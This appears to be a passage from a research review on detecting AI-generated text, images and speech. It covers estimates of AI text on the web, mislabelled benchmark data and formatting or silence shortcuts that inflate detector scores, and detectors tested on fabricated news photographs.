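The main estimates for web pages come from detectors. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran Pangram's freely available detector, Open Pangram, on 10,000 English pages that the Common Crawl web archive collected in July 2026. It flagged 10% of all the pages and over a third of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used the same detector and archive, added a second detector, Binoculars, for English pages, and corrected for both detectors' errors. It estimates that 24% of pages in all languages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 30% on .com sites but about 6% on .edu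 and .gov sites, so a detector builder's choice of sites greatly affects how much synthetic text enters the data labelled human.

New pages contain a higher share of AI text than the web as a whole. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by Graphite, a search-marketing firm, that about half of new English-language articles have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025. Graphite made the estimate using three commercial detectors.

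For English-only pages, *The uneven rise* gives 33%, more than three times the figure from Bestvater and colleagues. Correcting for the detector's errors is unlikely to explain the gap alone. The Pew Research Center, which published the lower figure, says that Open Pangram flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. At that false-positive rate, if 33% of pages contained AI text and the detector flagged 10% of all pages, it would have detected only 28% of the pages with AI text. In the benchmarks behind the higher estimate, it detected about 73% of fully AI-generated English text.

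The two studies set different thresholds, and the looser one, which produced the higher estimate, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. Pew's stricter threshold may miss most lightly edited pages, or the other study may overcorrect. The samples also differ, since *The uneven rise* left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text.

Estimates of this kind are circular when used to judge how clean a detector's training data are, because the detector labels any synthetic text it misses as human. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, 200 by familiar chatbots and 100 by others. A detector that catches 95% of the first group and 10% of the second flags 200 pages. A researcher who had tested it only on the familiar chatbots would divide 200 by 0.95 and conclude that about 21% of the pages were machine-written, when the true share is 30%.

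*The uneven rise* shows how much a measured detection rate depends on the test material. Open Pangram caught 90% of fully AI-generated English text when the tests included a benchmark that had also supplied its training data, and 73% without that benchmark. Using the higher rate would have lowered the estimate of AI text on the web by about a fifth. For web pages after 2021, the researchers could not tell from the flags alone whether the detection rate or the amount of AI text had changed, so they had to assume that the detection rate stayed fairly close to its value on benchmarks.

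A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. Pew checked its results against Pangram's commercial detector, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. But Pew had chosen Open Pangram's threshold to match that detector. Most pages are also easy to agree on, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.61 out of 1. *The uneven rise* left Pangram's commercial detector out of its estimate because the detector's misses overlap too much with Open Pangram's. Binoculars makes more independent mistakes, but the study's model implies that it could barely tell AI pages from human ones in this sample, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram.

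Bestvater and colleagues also counted a few habits typical of AI writing, a method that doesn't require a detector. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in early 2023, and phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" were nearly three times as frequent. These counts confirm the direction of the trend, but not the share of pages involved.

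People paid to write new text may not write it themselves. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes giving the same five-minute survey to paid participants on two platforms, Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Detection heuristics flagged 8% of 50 respondents on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk as using language models. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. With so few respondents, the Prolific rate could be from about 2% to 19%, but the difference between the platforms is too large to be chance. Both rates also depend on how well the heuristics work.

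These are all estimates for text. Photographs have no vocabulary to count, so an estimate for an image collection would have to rely on a detector, which would be circular in the same way, or on records of where each image came from.

### Human text from before ChatGPT

The usual defence is to accept only old human text. *Learning to Rewrite* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024), for example, used no human text from after 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The estimates of contamination use similar cutoffs. Kobak and colleagues based their expected word frequencies on text from 2021 and 2022, and Graphite measured false positives on 15,700 articles from the period between January 2020 and ChatGPT's release.

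Older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 generated some web text before then, but probably very little. In a random sample of pages from before 2022, Open Pangram flagged 1,593, and Pangram's commercial detector flagged none of them. Since the two detectors tend to miss the same AI texts, this is weaker evidence than a check by an unrelated detector would be.

A cut-off also requires dates the builder can trust. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples stated a publication date, and someone may have rewritten a page dated 2019 since then. An archived copy from 2019 is safer, because later changes to the live page do not affect it.

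The human texts then become dated while the generators are kept current. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) describes a family of benchmarks in which this happened. SemEval-2024 reused human texts from an earlier dataset, M4, and COLING-2025 reused them again while adding newer generators such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. A detector trained on such data could treat a recent topic or expression as a sign of AI because the human texts are too old to contain it.

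How quickly this becomes a problem probably depends on events. Kobak and colleagues found that between 2013 and 2019, no word's share of abstracts exceeded expectation by more than one percentage point. In 2021, the share of abstracts containing at least one of four words related to COVID-19 was 6.9 points above expectation. An archive that ended in 2019 would have missed a major subject of medical writing two years later. Synthetic mirrors of old texts prevent the classes from differing in topic, but neither class then covers anything new. These word counts show that language changes, but they don't measure how many errors a detector makes as a result.

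AI may also change how people write without its help. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that people have begun to copy the vocabulary of language models in speech, and that writers now avoid words known as signs of AI. They do not know which effect is stronger, but expect both to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct AI editing. Copying would make their estimates too high. If copying alone had raised the human frequency of "these" from 33% to 40%, the minimum share of AI-assisted abstracts would fall from 25% to 0.10 / 0.60, or 17%. Copying would also make a detector trained on older prose more likely to mistake unassisted writing for AI text. Avoidance would have the opposite effects.

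A builder who follows the cut-off cannot measure either effect on false positives, because the test set contains no current human prose. Even old text can give a very different false positive rate if it comes from a different source. *The uneven rise* set Open Pangram's English threshold to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. These errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them.

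For later pages, the researchers had to assume how far the false-positive rate might have moved. Their starting assumption was that a typical shift would take a rate of 4.5% to somewhere between about 2.8% and 7.2%. The data can then adjust this estimate, but nobody can check the result directly without pages known to be written by humans.

One way to collect current human prose is to record people writing it. The AITDNA dataset contains 95 essays and scientific texts that recruited authors wrote without AI and 258 that they wrote with current language models. It also gives the share of each text that the model produced. Such records make it possible to label text as human without relying on an old cut-off date or a detector's judgement, but 95 texts are far too few to train a detector or to measure a false-positive rate well below 1%.

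### Wrong labels in DetectRL

A cut-off does not prevent mistakes in handling the data. DetectRL is a benchmark of human and machine texts, including scientific abstracts, news, stories and reviews. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found that 10,847 of the 32,574 records labelled human in one of DetectRL's prepared training sets contain machine text. The matching evaluation set has the same fault in 336 of 1,008 records.

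Shill and Nandi traced the affected records back to the original collection and confirmed each text's identity by comparing short sequences of characters. The original collection is correct, so the error arose when the prepared sets were assembled. In both sets, the mislabelled share is almost exactly one third, which suggests a systematic error rather than scattered mistakes.

Because the evaluation set has the same fault, even a perfect detector would appear to wrongly flag a third of the human writers. Measuring how much damage the wrong training labels do would require comparing a detector trained on the faulty set with one trained on a corrected set, with both tested on correct labels. The web estimates don't answer this question either, because a detector trained entirely on archived pages from 2019 is unaffected by the AI text of 2026.

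### Detectors as filters for new generators

Developers of language models also have reason to want clean human text. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) note in *SynthSentry* that models trained repeatedly on generated text lose rare facts and expressions while remaining fluent. They propose that, before training, developers score a collection by the variety of its vocabulary, its use of rare phrases and how much its predictability differs between several language models, then remove the most suspicious parts.

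Such a filter leaves behind the synthetic text it misses, as the old detector did when it cleaned the university's archive. Myakala and colleagues argue that what it misses will be the text that reads well. Their tests cannot confirm this, because the main one used crude, repetitive sentences they wrote by hand. Variety of vocabulary alone ranked the collections in that test by contamination slightly better than the combined score did.

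*The uneven rise* provides better evidence that the AI texts left after filtering are unusually hard to detect. On AI texts from the RAID benchmark, Pangram's commercial detector missed 4% of those that Open Pangram caught, but 36% of those that Open Pangram missed. Open Pangram caught 72% of the fully AI-generated texts. If a developer used it as a filter, the commercial detector would catch 64% of the remaining AI texts, compared with about 87% of the original ones. Detectors from different developers miss fewer of the same texts, but the overlap between Binoculars' and Open Pangram's misses was still moderate.

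A generator trained on the filtered text might become harder to detect, but this is only a conjecture. The synthetic text that remains may be a small part of the training data, and a chatbot's style also depends on its later training. The filter might also have little effect compared with other filters. According to Myakala and colleagues, developers already filter large collections by how predictable the text is to a language model. Developers who discard the least predictable text will tend to keep machine writing, which is usually predictable.

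Filtering can also do harm by deleting useful text. Myakala and colleagues mixed statements of eight invented facts into a small collection that was 70% synthetic, then trained a small language model on what remained after different amounts of filtering. Without filtering, the model recalled all eight facts when the synthetic text was handwritten and seven when a language model had produced it. Removing three-quarters of the collection reduced this to six and five respectively, because the filter had begun to delete statements of the facts. The synthetic text had done almost no harm, so the experiment could not show a benefit from removing it. It also did not test whether filtering made the model's output harder to detect. That would require training the same generator on filtered and unfiltered copies of a collection and running several detectors on the output of each.

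## Audits of the benchmarks

Even when every label is correct, a detector can do well on a benchmark (a shared dataset for comparing detectors) for reasons that don't carry over to new material. In *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024) note that competition entries score up to 99.9% while detectors do noticeably worse in real use, and they suspect that the datasets are too easy. Several teams have audited individual benchmarks for such shortcuts, and some have also tested whether detectors use them.

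### How test data can resemble training data

In the crudest form of evaluation leakage, the same essay appears in both the training and test sets. More often, the two sets share a generator, a set of prompts, a source of human-made items or a way of processing files. If a builder creates the two sets by splitting one dataset at random, they share all of these.

A detector can perform much better on texts from the generator it was trained on than on texts from other generators. *RAID* tested a detector trained only on the output of GPT-2, with the threshold set to flag 5% of human texts. The detector caught at least 95% of GPT-2's texts in each of five kinds of writing, but only 25% to 70% of those by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Mistral.

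Prompts shared between training and test sets are harder to notice. All of RAID's synthetic texts, in both sets, come from the same short templates, such as "Write a recipe for" followed by a title. People who use chatbots give them drafts, notes and examples. Epoch AI's comparison showed that detectors miss many more passages when the model has an author's work to imitate, so a test with only basic prompts can be much too easy.

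The best evidence on the effect of taking real training and test items from the same source comes from ASVspoof, a series of competitions in detecting artificial speech. Results are usually given as an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misclassifies equal shares of real and synthetic recordings. Guessing gives 50%. The organisers' overview, *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), breaks down the deepfake track's results by the origin of the real recordings. The winning system had an error rate of 0.55% when the real test recordings came from the same collection as those in the training set. With real recordings from two other collections, its error rates were 17.0% and 23.4%, although the synthetic recordings were the same in all three tests. The system had apparently learned the sound of one collection and scored other real speech as more likely to be synthetic.

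Some links between training and test data affect scores less. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that M4, a text benchmark, stores each of its human arXiv abstracts about five times, once per generator, so a random split puts copies of the same abstract in both the training and test sets. When they kept near-identical texts on the same side of the split in M4 and nine other datasets, average scores fell by only about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

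### Pangram's entry in the RAID competition

A detector's developers can also train on a benchmark's own training set before reporting a score on its test set. RAID contains over six million texts, made by collecting about 2,000 human texts for each of eight kinds of writing, having 11 language models write counterparts, and disguising the results in 11 ways. To account for detectors trained on its data, RAID hides the labels of 10% of the data and lists those detectors separately, relying on developers to report which group they belong to.

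Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025), in *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*, openly describe training on RAID for a competition. They began with a detector trained on Pangram's own data. It rarely flagged RAID's human texts but missed many of its AI texts, because the benchmark includes output from older and cruder models, such as GPT-2 and MPT, that Pangram had not trained on. They then ran the detector on RAID's training set, added the 50,000 AI texts with the largest prediction errors and their human counterparts to the training data, and trained again.

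The final detector caught 99.3% of undisguised AI texts at a 5% false-positive rate, and 97.7% of disguised ones. Binoculars, which had not been trained on RAID, caught 79.0% of the undisguised texts.

The rules allowed this. Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who organised the competition, explain in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* that it was meant to show whether one detector can cover many generators and kinds of writing that its developers know in advance. They therefore gave entrants examples of every generator and kind of writing, and held back only particular articles for the test. The 99.3% is good evidence that one detector can do this, but it does not show how the detector would perform on a generator missing from RAID. Emi and colleagues note that their method is not generally possible in real use, where labelled AI texts are scarcer than human ones.

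The scoring was generous too. For each detector and each kind of writing, the organisers chose the threshold that flagged 5% of the human texts, whereas a university cannot tune a threshold to the essays it is about to check. Entrants may also have trained on some of the human test texts, since the organisers had given them links to the public collections these came from. A detector that had memorised those texts would give them low scores, which would lower its threshold and let it catch more AI text. The organisers consider this unlikely because the collections are so large.

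RAID also has shortcuts. Dugan and colleagues found that none of the human recipes had numbered steps while all the generated ones did, and that human abstracts contained regular line breaks. After they removed the worst cases by hand, a detector trained and tested on RAID scored 89.67, down from 92.67.

Recipes and abstracts were the easiest kinds of writing for the competing detectors on average. Dugan and colleagues suggest that this is because both are formulaic, but the results fit at least as well with detectors having learned a shortcut from RAID's formatting. One weak entry caught 99% of AI recipes and 83% of AI abstracts but less than 8% of AI news, Wikipedia articles, books, reviews and poems. Recipes and abstracts were the two hardest kinds for Binoculars, which had not learned from RAID's formatting, though this may be because it struggles with formulaic human writing. Pangram's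 entry almost certainly did not use the line breaks, because its software reduces every run of spaces and breaks to a single space.

### Compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes

Image datasets have a similar problem with file formats. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined six datasets, including GenImage and the ProGAN dataset of Wang and colleagues. In all six, most or all of the photographs had been through JPEG compression, which discards some detail, while the generated images were PNG files, which preserve every pixel.

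They first compressed GenImage's generated images and gave them to detectors trained on the original dataset. Even light compression made the detectors classify most of the images as real, and average accuracy fell to 54%. Compression can also destroy the generator's traces, so this result does not prove that the detectors relied on compression.

Photographs have no such traces to destroy, so Grommelt and colleagues repeated the test with uncompressed portrait photographs. A detector trained on Midjourney images recognised 80.45% of them as real before compression, 94.84% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. So the detector did treat compression as a sign that an image was real, but it must also have learned something else, because it recognised most of the photographs without that cue.

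Image size was a second shortcut. Each generator in GenImage produces images of one fixed size, from 128 to 1,024 pixels wide, while the photographs vary in size. The detectors resize every image to 224 pixels, which leaves marks that depend on how much the image was resized. Detectors made more mistakes on photographs that were close in size to the generated images they had trained on.

Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors on photographs that shared one compression setting and on generated images compressed to match. These detectors performed much better on compressed test images, but accuracy across generators improved only slightly. It improved much more when the photographs also matched the generated images in size.

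| Network | Trained on original GenImage | Trained with compression and size matched |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 71.68% | 82.74% |
| Swin-T | 74.09% | 85.83% |

These figures are average accuracies across GenImage's generators for detectors trained on 512-pixel images from one of three generators. Accuracy improved even though the matched training sets were less than a quarter of the size. Grommelt and colleagues also balanced the subjects of the images and changed how they cropped them, so the gain is not purely an effect of image size.

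Accuracy did fall in one case, by about seven percentage points, when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on Wukong. The two generators make images of the same size, and some of the apparent transfer between them had come from the size shortcut. A shortcut can therefore inflate or depress a score, depending on whether the test images share it. Training on photographs paired with their own copies at the same dimensions, as Rajan and colleagues did, avoids the size shortcut.

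### Line breaks in scientific abstracts

Voznyuk and Grabovoy audited ten collections of scientific texts from six benchmarks. They trained logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, on 27 surface features of each text, such as its length, average word length, vocabulary variety, and how often it contains digits, capitals, line breaks and each of several punctuation marks. None of these features shows which words the text contains.

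They measured performance by macro-F1. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its texts that the classifier finds with the share of the texts given that label that really belong to the class. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that gives every text the same label scores 0.333 if the classes are equally large. The simple classifier scored between 0.833 and 0.997 without using any of the words in the texts. The table shows six of the ten collections.

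| Collection | 27 features | 27 features, formatting standardised | Four formatting features alone (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| IDMGSP, paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
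| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

Line breaks were the main cue in the arXiv abstracts. The human abstracts kept the line wrapping of their source, with a typical line of 76 characters, while the models' abstracts had no line breaks. In the SemEval collection, every human abstract also contained a double space, compared with 2% of the machine ones, so searching for two spaces in a row classifies about 99% of these abstracts correctly. In the COLING collection, the difference in double spaces was removed, but the difference in line breaks remains.

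A cue's presence in the data does not prove that detectors use it. To test whether detectors use formatting, Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written texts the formatting of human ones. They measured line length and the frequency of double spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes in each collection's human texts, then reformatted the machine texts to match. A program checked that no letter or digit had changed. As a placebo, they also reformatted the same texts to match the collection's machine formatting. They subtracted the placebo's effect because a detector that is sensitive to any edit should react to both versions.

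They tried this on three public detectors that had not trained on these benchmarks. One, built to catch ChatGPT's answers in the HC3 dataset, caught only 32% to 44% of the machine-written arXiv abstracts before re-wrapping. Re-wrapping reversed 42% to 58% of these correct decisions, beyond the placebo's effect. Across all machine-written abstracts, including those it had missed, its average score fell by 0.20 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector fell by 0.12 to 0.14, and that of RADAR, whose developers had trained it against a paraphrasing model, hardly changed.

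The reversed decisions could exaggerate the effect. A weak detector may catch mainly the texts whose formatting looks most machine-like, and human formatting would change those texts more than the placebo does. IDMGSP allows a check because its formatting difference is reversed. About 24% of its machine texts contain line breaks and none of its human texts do, so the human formatting removes line breaks and the placebo adds them. If the HC3 detector associates line breaks with human authors, the placebo should harm detection more than the human formatting does. If the earlier result came only from which texts the detector had caught, the human formatting should still do more harm.

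The placebo reversed 41.8% of the detector's correct decisions on IDMGSP, and the human formatting reversed 7.9%. This is a good control because the detector and the kind of edit stayed the same, and only the class with the line breaks changed. On CHEAT, where the classes have the same formatting, the two edits had about the same effect.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also trained a network called RoBERTa as a detector on each arXiv collection. Each detector scored at least 0.995 on the collection it was trained on. On four collections from unrelated benchmarks without this flaw, the detectors scored 0.333, which means they gave every text the same label. When they standardised the formatting before training, the average score on these four collections rose to 0.652, while scores on the arXiv collections fell by 0.225. A score of 0.652 is still poor, so removing the shortcut did not by itself produce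 a good detector.

The shortcut also distorts comparisons between networks. DeBERTa, a network similar to RoBERTa, discards line breaks before it processes a text. It scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the arXiv collections, and standardising the formatting barely changed its scores. RoBERTa appears much better at detecting AI text on these benchmarks because it processes the line breaks.

### Leftover chatbot phrases

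The wording of some synthetic texts in the DetectRL benchmark reveals their origin. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks*, found that 94.7% of Claude's texts began with "Here is" or something similar. Others contained refusals or repeated parts of the prompt, and 98.5% of Claude's texts had at least one such pattern. The share was much lower for the other three models. They call this contamination, but the affected texts are correctly labelled as synthetic, so this is a separate fault from the machine texts that Shill and Nandi found among DetectRL's human records.

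Dingfelder and Riess trained a detector on the Claude texts and the human texts. It classified 99.9% of ordinary test texts correctly. When they put a phrase announcing a seven-sentence abstract in front of 560 human texts, the detector classified only 12.1% of them as human. A second detector, trained after they had removed the leftover phrases, still classified 97.1% of them as human.

The shortcut should rarely make a detector flag honest writers, who seldom begin an essay this way. Dingfelder and Riess also found little sign that it makes detectors miss AI texts whose users have deleted the phrase. They trained one detector on Claude's original abstracts and another on cleaned ones, then tested both on other kinds of writing and other models. The detector trained on the original abstracts had an AUROC of 0.878 whether or not the test texts still contained the phrases, so it had evidently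 learned other cues too. The one trained on cleaned abstracts did slightly worse, at 0.846 and 0.854.

It is unclear why the phrases did so little harm here when the line breaks made Voznyuk and Grabovoy's detectors useless on other benchmarks. One possible reason is that Dingfelder and Riess tested only on other parts of DetectRL. If its classes differ in some other way throughout the benchmark, both detectors could have relied on that difference.

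### Silence in speech recordings

In speech data, the best-known shortcut is the length of the silence before and after the words. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) that the real recordings in the ASVspoof 2019 dataset had much longer silences than most of the synthetic ones. Text-to-speech systems usually produce no silence at either end, partly because developers trim it from the training recordings.

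Müller and colleagues trained a small network on only the length of the silence at the start of each recording, and its equal error rate was 15.1%. They also trained a more powerful network on the full recordings, and its error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when they trimmed the silence from the test recordings. Removing silence from the training data raised the error rate of RawNet2, an official baseline in the next competition, from 3.6% to 15.5%.

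Trimming silence may overstate the harm done by the shortcut, because it also removes legitimate evidence. The silence in a real recording contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a speech generator may fail to imitate. Müller and colleagues therefore object only when the length of silence differs between real and generated speech.

*DeepFake Doctor* (2025) reports that in FakeAVCeleb, a dataset of manipulated videos, the fake audio tracks begin with a short silence that the real ones lack. A detector that had learned from ASVspoof to associate silence with real speech would be misled by this. Detectors never trained on fakes were unaffected by the silence.

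Without telling the entrants, the organisers of the 2021 competition included some test recordings from which they had cut everything except speech. The ten best systems did substantially worse on these, especially when the fakes came from text-to-speech systems. Voice conversion, which makes one person's recording sound like someone else, keeps the original silences, so their length is less useful for detecting these fakes. The hidden recordings did not count towards the rankings, but researchers have used them since. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026), for example, tests detectors on them so that the detectors cannot rely on silence.

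The next edition, described in *ASVspoof 5* (2024), took its real speech from more than 4,000 people recorded outside studios, whereas earlier editions had used around 100 speakers recorded in an echo-free room. According to *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), the organisers also trimmed the silence and evened out the loudness in the test data, but left both differences in the training data. A detector can still learn to rely on these differences, but doing so will no longer improve its score.

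Researchers still train on the 2019 data. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), Elabid and Arar used it to train small classifiers on the output of each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a general-purpose speech network. Trimming silence from only the test recordings raised the equal error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. Some builders now look for such problems before releasing a dataset. For the speech database *STOPA* (2025), they checked for differences in silence, loudness, length and energy, and trimmed the silence at both ends.

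### Differences in style

Some benchmarks are easy because people and models write differently. In GPABench2 and CHEAT, formatting hardly separates the classes, but Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that a simple classifier based on word counts scored at least 0.99. They attribute this to a difference in average word length between human and machine abstracts. This difference is legitimate evidence, and removing it would make the benchmarks less realistic.

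A useful test is whether someone could remove the difference without changing the text or picture itself. Changing the line breaks in an abstract or converting a PNG file to JPEG leaves the text or picture the same, but changing the average word length means rewriting the abstract.

Some cues come from the generator, but a benchmark makes them look more reliable than they would be in use. Most users delete a chatbot's opening phrase before passing the text off as their own. Chatbots often number the steps in a recipe, but so do plenty of cooks, and the complete absence of numbers from RAID's human recipes probably reflects how the recipes were collected.

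ChatGPT wrote all the machine abstracts in GPABench2 and CHEAT, so a classifier that does well on them may have learned only the real differences between human writing and ChatGPT's, which may not apply to other models.

### From a dataset to a product

Audits like these can show that a dataset contains a shortcut and how high a detector could score using only that shortcut. They are much less informative about how a detector will do on other datasets. Across Voznyuk and Grabovoy's ten collections, the better the 27 features separated the classes, the more the HC3 detector relied on formatting, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But how well the features separated the classes in a collection did not predict how much worse detectors trained on it did on other collections. The correlation was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with only ten collections.

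A flaw in a public benchmark may not affect a commercial detector, because its developers may have trained it on different data or standardised the formatting first. The product may also differ from the version entered in the benchmark. Emi and colleagues say that Pangram's commercial detector requires longer texts than its RAID entry, wrongly flags fewer human texts and is worse at detecting text from old models such as GPT-2. The RAID score therefore does not measure the product's performance, which could be better or worse depending on what a customer wants to check.

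The re-wrapping test works on products because it needs only the detector's scores. A university could submit 100 chatbot essays with and without added line breaks and see whether the verdicts change. If they do, the detector is easy to fool. Otherwise, the university has ruled out one shortcut, but it still doesn't know how often the detector is wrong about its students' essays.

Auditors can also test only the cues they think of. Researchers published on the length of silence as a cue in 2021, but it took until November 2026 for *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* to report that, in a large collection of deepfake videos, file size is strongly associated with whether a video is fake.

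## Detectors tested on material in circulation

Tests on images and texts that people have posted avoid many benchmark shortcuts, because the test's builder did not generate the synthetic items or prepare the files. But the labels have to come from outside evidence, not from another detector. For images, journalists and fact-checkers sometimes supply this evidence by finding the original of an altered photograph or getting its maker to explain it.

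### Fabricated news photographs

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated publicly, many as evidence for false claims about events, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. Language models searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts for candidates. Human reviewers accepted an image as synthetic only if there was evidence about that particular image, such as a creator's disclosure, the original photograph, a visible generator mark or a published investigation. A false caption was not enough, because many debunked images are genuine photographs of something else. Yu and colleagues used no detector to select images, though some of the fact-checkers they relied on may have used one.

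They tested 24 systems, including multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. The table gives the average for each kind.

| Kind of system | Number | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image detectors | 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Multimodal models specialised in detection | 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General-purpose multimodal models | 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |

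The ten image detectors scored between 50% and 67%, each 5 to 36 percentage points below its own average on eight other benchmarks. The top two, B-Free and Dual Data Alignment, were both trained on photographs and closely matched synthetic versions of them. B-Free ranked first but caught only 36% of the AI images.

Scores fell most for two detectors that Yu and colleagues had trained themselves. The better one averaged 95% on the eight other benchmarks and scored 61% on the new one. Some of its training images came from WildRF, one of the eight, but the average without WildRF is still 94%. A badly placed threshold doesn't explain the drop, because the detector's AUROC also fell, from 0.99 to 0.57, which means it had almost lost the ability to rank AI images above photographs.

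Circulation on social media doesn't by itself make images this hard to classify. ITW-SM, one of the eight benchmarks, consists of images from major social platforms. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and Karageorgiou, 2025) introduced it to show that detectors with excellent benchmark scores struggle on such images. Yet B-Free scored 90% on it, and the better of the two new detectors scored 91%. The AI images in ITW-SM came from accounts and communities that openly share generated work, whereas many of those in WildAIGC-Bench had passed as news photographs.

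The new benchmark has its own biases. It can include only fabrications that somebody exposed or disclosed, and nobody knows how these differ from fabrications that went unnoticed. Two news sites supplied 59% of the photographs, while the AI images came from 162 sites, many of them run by fact-checkers. The photographs and AI images may therefore differ in how websites processed the files, which could raise or lower a detector's score. Giving every source page equal weight changed B-Free's balanced accuracy only from 66.6% to 65.1%, but this weighting does not remove differences between websites.

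### Edits and knowledge of events

Small edits explain some of the misses. Yu and colleagues found the original photographs for 20 of the edited images. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the 24 systems classified both versions as real. In one pair, somebody had erased two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone, and none of the systems classified both versions correctly. B-Free gave the edited version a higher score in 13 of the 20 pairs, compared with about ten expected from guessing, and classified both versions correctly in only four.

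An edit like this leaves most of the photograph untouched, so a detector trained on wholly generated images has little generated content to detect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) also reports that an image detector did better on fully generated images than on partly edited ones, although the two kinds came from different datasets and were in different formats. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as synthetic. Yu and colleagues count a real image as synthetic if AI has enhanced it. In one such image, AI had invented facial details missing from blurry footage, and 23 of the 24 systems classified it as real.

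Edits do not fully explain the shortfall. Sixteen systems also missed a wholly invented aerial view of a hospital in Jamaica after a hurricane. Twenty pairs are too few to show how much edits contribute.

General-purpose models can use knowledge that image detectors lack. Kimi K3 flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, and its explanation was that the sign had survived the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the same picture on the grounds that the light and terrain looked right for a hillside fire. A model's explanation may not be the real reason for its answer, but a cropping experiment gives firmer evidence that these models use context. Yu and colleagues took 126 images that had appeared inside a post or collage and compared results with and without the surroundings. Cropping lowered the share that general-purpose models caught by an average of 13 percentage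 points and raised the share that image detectors caught by five. The general-purpose models' average fell by 45 points in the 12 cases where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and text about the claim, but it hardly changed where the crop removed neither.

The averages in the table come from the cropped versions, so captions and watermarks around the picture can't explain the general-purpose models' lead. Prior exposure might explain it, because these images had circulated widely, often alongside articles debunking them, and a model may have seen both in training. A newspaper, however, needs to check pictures posted that morning, which no article has debunked yet.

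General-purpose models and image detectors catch different AI images. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system at 79%, caught 45 of the 94 AI images that all ten image detectors missed, while B-Free, an image detector, caught 79 of the 240 that Gemini missed. Flagging an image when either of two systems flags it also combines their false alarms, so pairing a general-purpose model with an image detector improved on the general-purpose model's balanced accuracy in only 35 of 80 pairings.

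### Falling detection rates on X

Measuring whether detectors are getting worse requires images from different periods. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) used images from the social network X, where users can attach "Community Notes" to misleading posts. The study took 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 whose notes indicated AI generation. For the real class, it took an equal number of genuine images from each year, all posted with misleading captions. It ran the same versions of six systems on every image. The table shows the percentage of AI images that four of the systems caught.

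| System | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (image detector) | 74.7 | 39.3 |
| B-Free (image detector) | 70.7 | 41.7 |
| Gemma 3 (multimodal model) | 82.2 | 62.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (multimodal model) | 61.1 | 45.7 |

False-positive rates stayed within a narrow range. For RINE the rate was about 31% over the whole period.

The detectors did not change, so the images must have. If X had started to compress every upload more heavily, the scores of genuine photographs would probably have shifted too, and the false-positive rate, at 31%, could have risen or fallen. Only the scores of the AI images changed, which suggests that people were making them differently. New generators are the most likely reason, and the number of notes about AI images often rose when a major generator came out. However, Chrysidis and colleagues don't know which generator made each image. People may also have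 started using generators in new ways, for example to alter photographs instead of inventing scenes.

The labels are less certain than those in WildAIGC-Bench. Chrysidis and colleagues searched each note for keywords and had Gemma 3 classify the post, image and note together. If the two methods disagreed, Gemma classified the post again, this time given the keyword result, and they used the majority label. In a sample of 100 images per category, the resulting labels matched manual ones for 91% of AI images and 92% of miscaptioned images.

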